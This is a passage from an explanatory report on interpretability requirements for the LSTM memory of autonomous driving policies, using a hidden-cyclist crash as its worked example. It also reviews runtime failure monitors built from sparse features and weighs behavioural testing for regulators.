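The memory's contents need names that refer to the road, to objects and to time, such as "cyclist behind the van, last seen 2.0 seconds ago". One model is the list in slides from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2021), which gives each road user an identity, a time, a position, a speed, an acceleration, a size, a class, an age and a confidence. Each name should be tested on new drives to see whether it still fits. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) apply such a test to robot arms in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They choose each name on one set of runs and count it only if it is right at least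 90% of the time on others. In a car, the name should also be more accurate than a prediction from the current observation.

The record also needs a history of when the policy wrote, changed and dropped each item. This requirement is inferred from the LSTM equations, in which many histories can produce the same value and an output gate can hide an item that the cell still holds. The history therefore has to distinguish dropping an item from no longer showing it. In a simulator, an engineer knows exactly when the van hides the cyclist and can check whether the entry appears within a step or two. The EU rules allow timestamps to be wrong by up to a second in either direction, a range of twenty control steps.

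To prove that the policy uses an item in its memory, an engineer has to change that item. Deleting a cyclist from the memory should stop the car from slowing down, and adding a false cyclist should make it slow down. Random edits serve as a control. The Sokoban studies and Ahmed and colleagues provide models for this test, but when testing a memory, the engineer should make the edit only once.

Even if the policy uses every named item, most of a decision may depend on something else in the memory. The record therefore needs a measure of how much it explains. This is also an inference, though Taufeeque and colleagues did something similar when they compared the effects of replacing labelled and unlabelled channels. An engineer could take one memory from a drive with a hidden cyclist and another from a matching drive without one, and compute

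$$\text{share explained} = \frac{b_{\text{named}} - b_0}{b_{\text{full}} - b_0}$$

Here b_full and b_0 are how hard the car brakes with the first and second memories, and b_named is how hard it brakes after the engineer copies only the named items from the first memory into the second. If b_full is 2.0 m/s², b_0 is 0.2 m/s² and b_named is 1.6 m/s², the named items explain 1.4/1.8, or 78%, of the difference. If some items matter only in combination, the engineer has to copy them together, because each would seem to explain nothing by itself.

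Each item needs an age and a degree of uncertainty. ITU's list includes an age and a confidence, but for hidden road users the record should also give the time since the sensors last detected them. To test the uncertainty, an engineer can collect all entries that give a 70% chance of a cyclist behind a van and check whether a cyclist was there in about 70% of those cases.

The reading should remain accurate on long drives and in rare scenes. This requirement is an inference from two findings, that stored values drift and that the finite-state machines failed in unusual situations. To check for drift, an engineer could stage the hidden cyclist in the first minute of a drive and again after an hour. The engineer also needs to report results for rare scenes separately and repeat the tests after each retraining, since cell 17 may then represent something else.

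Speed matters mainly for a monitor in the car. At ten decisions per second, perception, control and monitoring must together finish within 100 milliseconds. Linear probes for 100 items, each reading all 512 numbers in the LSTM's state, need about 51,000 multiplications, a tenth of what the LSTM layer needs. Integrated gradients over the last two seconds, with 20 interpolation steps from the baseline, would take 400 LSTM steps forward and 400 backward per decision. A car could run the probes all the time and compute the attributions later. The test should use the longest delay on the car's own computer, because an average can hide the moments when the monitor is too slow.

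Finally, the car should drive almost as well with a readable memory as without one. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) report in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the automotive community generally sees a trade-off between safety and explainability. Performance can drop considerably, as it did when Lu and Liu quantised the memory for their underwater platform. A fair test trains the same policy several times with the readable design and several times without it, on the same experience. Methods that only analyse a policy after training don't affect its driving.

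### The hidden cyclist, recorded twice

Suppose a car approaches a van at 30 km/h, and a cyclist disappears behind the van 25 metres ahead. The car slows down but speeds up again after 3.2 seconds. After five seconds, the cyclist rides out and the car hits them.

With an ordinary LSTM, the investigator has the collision flag, the car's speed and the camera images. Suppose the manufacturer has also saved every cell value, which the rules don't require. The images show the cyclist disappearing, and the speed data show the car slowing down and speeding up. Cell 17 falls from 0.72 to 0.26 over the five seconds, cell 90 rises, and most of the others change slightly.

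At least four explanations fit this record. The policy may never have stored the cyclist and slowed down only because of the van. It may have stored the cyclist and then forgotten. It may have kept the cyclist in memory but estimated that they had probably turned into a driveway. Or it may have predicted that the cyclist would be there and still weighted progress more heavily than the risk. A developer would need to know which one is true because each has a different remedy: respectively, training with occlusion, longer training sequences, better predictions of what cyclists do, and a different reward.

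A memory that met the requirements might leave this record instead:

| Seconds since the cyclist disappeared | Entry | Chance that the cyclist is still there | Share of the braking explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | written: cyclist behind van, 25 m ahead | 1.00 | – |
| 1.0 | kept | 0.74 | 78% |
| 2.0 | kept | 0.50 | 74% |
| 3.2 | dropped | 0.02 | – |
| 5.0 | no entry; collision | – | – |

The policy stored the cyclist in memory, and this entry explains most of the braking. Up to two seconds, the policy's estimates match the correct ones from the earlier driveway example. It then forgot the cyclist too early. At 3.2 seconds, its estimate falls to almost zero, while the correct estimate would still be about 0.3.

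A developer could then look for a cause in the training. In the agent of Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, for instance, the learning signal reaches back at most 3.2 seconds. If the memory of the cyclist also faded after about 3.2 seconds, that limit might be the cause, but the match wouldn't prove it, since gates can hold a value for longer. The developer could also restore the memory in a copy of the policy at 3.2 seconds and replay the drive. If the car then stayed slow, forgetting the cyclist would explain why it sped up in the original drive.

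### How the existing methods measure up

No method has met all eight requirements on any network. In the table, "yes" means at least one study has largely met the requirement on some network, "partly" means the evidence has important gaps, and "no" means no study has shown it. The speed entries are estimates based on the amount of computation. Few of these results come from driving policies trained by reinforcement learning.

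| Requirement | Reading single cells | Attribution through time | Probes with edits | Dynamical analysis | Finite-state machines | Readable designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named contents | partly | no | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| History of each item | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly |
| Proof of use by intervention | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly | partly |
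| Share of the decision explained | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | no |
| Uncertainty and age | no | partly | no | no | no | partly |
| Long drives and rare scenes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Fast enough to run in the car | yes | no | yes | no | yes | mostly |
| Little loss of driving performance | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly |

Probes with edits come closest overall, mainly because of the Sokoban experiments. Those experiments benefited from a memory laid out as a grid and a board that was always fully visible, so the "yes" for named contents may not carry over to a plain LSTM in traffic. Finite-state machines provide the clearest history because every change of state is an explicit transition, but they need too many states to include ages and probabilities. Attribution can show when the observation behind a decision occurred, but not what the memory kept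 of it.

The two weakest rows in the table are the one on uncertainty and age and the one on long drives and rare scenes. Both matter for hidden cyclists. Researchers could study uncertainty and age now by training probes to predict the belief state in a simulator. Long drives and rare scenes are harder to study because rare scenes provide few examples for training or testing a probe.

A developer could combine methods, using probes to name what the memory stores, edits to prove that the policy uses it, and attribution to find the frame that caused an entry. But the errors would compound. If the probe finds the cyclist in 90% of cases and attribution finds the right frame in 80% of those, the whole account is right in only 72% of all cases.

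### Monitoring a policy while it runs

Ahmed and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that a machine can monitor named internal features while a policy is running. They studied OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and π0.5, three large models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. These models learned largely from demonstrations and have no recurrent memory, so the study is not evidence about LSTM cells.

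The team trained sparse autoencoders on the models' internal activity. The one for OpenVLA had 16,384 features, of which about 50 were active at once. A fixed rule then gave features names from a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". For OpenVLA, the names had to hold at new starting positions and on a task absent from the autoencoder's training data. Individual neurons, random directions and an untrained copy of the model yielded no names that passed these tests.

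To check whether OpenVLA used the features, Ahmed and colleagues fixed one at a high value while the arm was moving. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, whereas random directions and other features changed it by at most 8 percentage points. In π0.5, fixing the feature for movement in one direction had the opposite effect, reducing the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The feature's name described it accurately, but anyone who used the name to predict the effect of an edit would have been wrong, which is a good reason to require interventions.

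The monitor tracks whether each named concept is active, how often it was active over three longer periods, and how often it switches on and off. It adds these numbers up with learned weights and raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. Because the total is a sum, the monitor can divide it exactly among the concepts. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active before "gripper near bowl", the monitor can report that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. The exact division applies only to the alarm and does not measure how much of the policy's decision the concepts explain.

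In simulation, the monitor detected 99% of π0.5's failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that used all of the internal activity detected 95%, with false alarms in 6%. The named version was therefore no less accurate here. Its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun, compared with 25 for the other monitor. For a car that acts ten times per second, ten steps last one second, and at 30 km/h it travels about 8 metres in that time. This may be too late, and signs of a coming collision also tended to appear late in the driving networks that Jeon and colleagues probed.

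The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. They gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and about a third of the π0.5 cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which did not cover every phase of the tasks. A list for driving that left out hidden road users would have the same weakness.

An inactive feature is weak evidence that the policy has not represented a concept, because the naming rule accepts a feature even if it is active in only 5% of the cases where its concept is true. Several features can share a name, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. For an investigator, "no cyclist in memory" may be the most important entry in the record, so a driving monitor would need a much stricter limit on missed cases.

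The results were also weaker on a physical robot. On the robot's two tasks, the main monitor scored 0.70 and 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and guessing could have produced either score. A variant the team had selected in advance detected 8 of 11 failures in placing a pot and lid on a stove, with one false alarm. The operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, and Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weaker results to these short recordings.

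### The case for testing behaviour instead

Many of the rules instead assume that a car's safety depends on what it does and where it drives, whatever its memory looks like. According to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, the new UN rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. Japan's representative explains, in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely more on safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer could include evidence from a readable memory in the safety case, but could also make the case without it.

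Limits on where and how fast a car may drive work even when nobody understands the policy. Under the EU rules, a car has to recognise the conditions it was approved for and stop safely when it reaches their boundaries. Braking at 4 m/s², the usual upper limit for such a stop, a car needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 9 metres from 30 km/h. A lower speed limit on streets with parked vans would therefore protect hidden cyclists whether or not the policy remembered them. General caution can also protect them, as Alberti showed by slowing down wherever its view ended.

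Measurements taken outside the network can also detect danger. A European Commission presentation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested simple indicators on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, and the time to collision scored 0.832. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), which aims to make near misses available for investigation, likewise focuses on outputs and outcomes.

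An approval authority can test memory just by observing how the car drives. On a track, it could have a cyclist disappear behind a van in half of the runs and leave the cyclist out of the others, then compare how the car passes the van. By varying how long the cyclist stays hidden, it could measure how long the memory affects the driving. The EU rules already mention blocked visibility as a factor in designing critical scenarios.

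Behavioural tests and limits on a car's use are a better-supported basis than a readable memory for deciding whether it may drive on public roads, though the tests cannot cover everything. The EU rules give an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. A fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to support this figure with 95% confidence from driving alone. A readable memory cannot replace those hours either, and there is little evidence that explanations make cars safer. Atakishiyev and colleagues wrote in 2024 that automotive researchers had not yet rigorously explored the safety benefits of explanations.

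The case for readable memory is stronger in debugging and crash investigation. One policy might forget the cyclist after 3.2 seconds, while another wrongly infers that the cyclist has turned into a driveway, and the two can behave identically in a crash. A tester could tell them apart by repeating the scene without the driveway, but would first have to suspect that the driveway mattered. A reliable record of the memory would show the difference directly.
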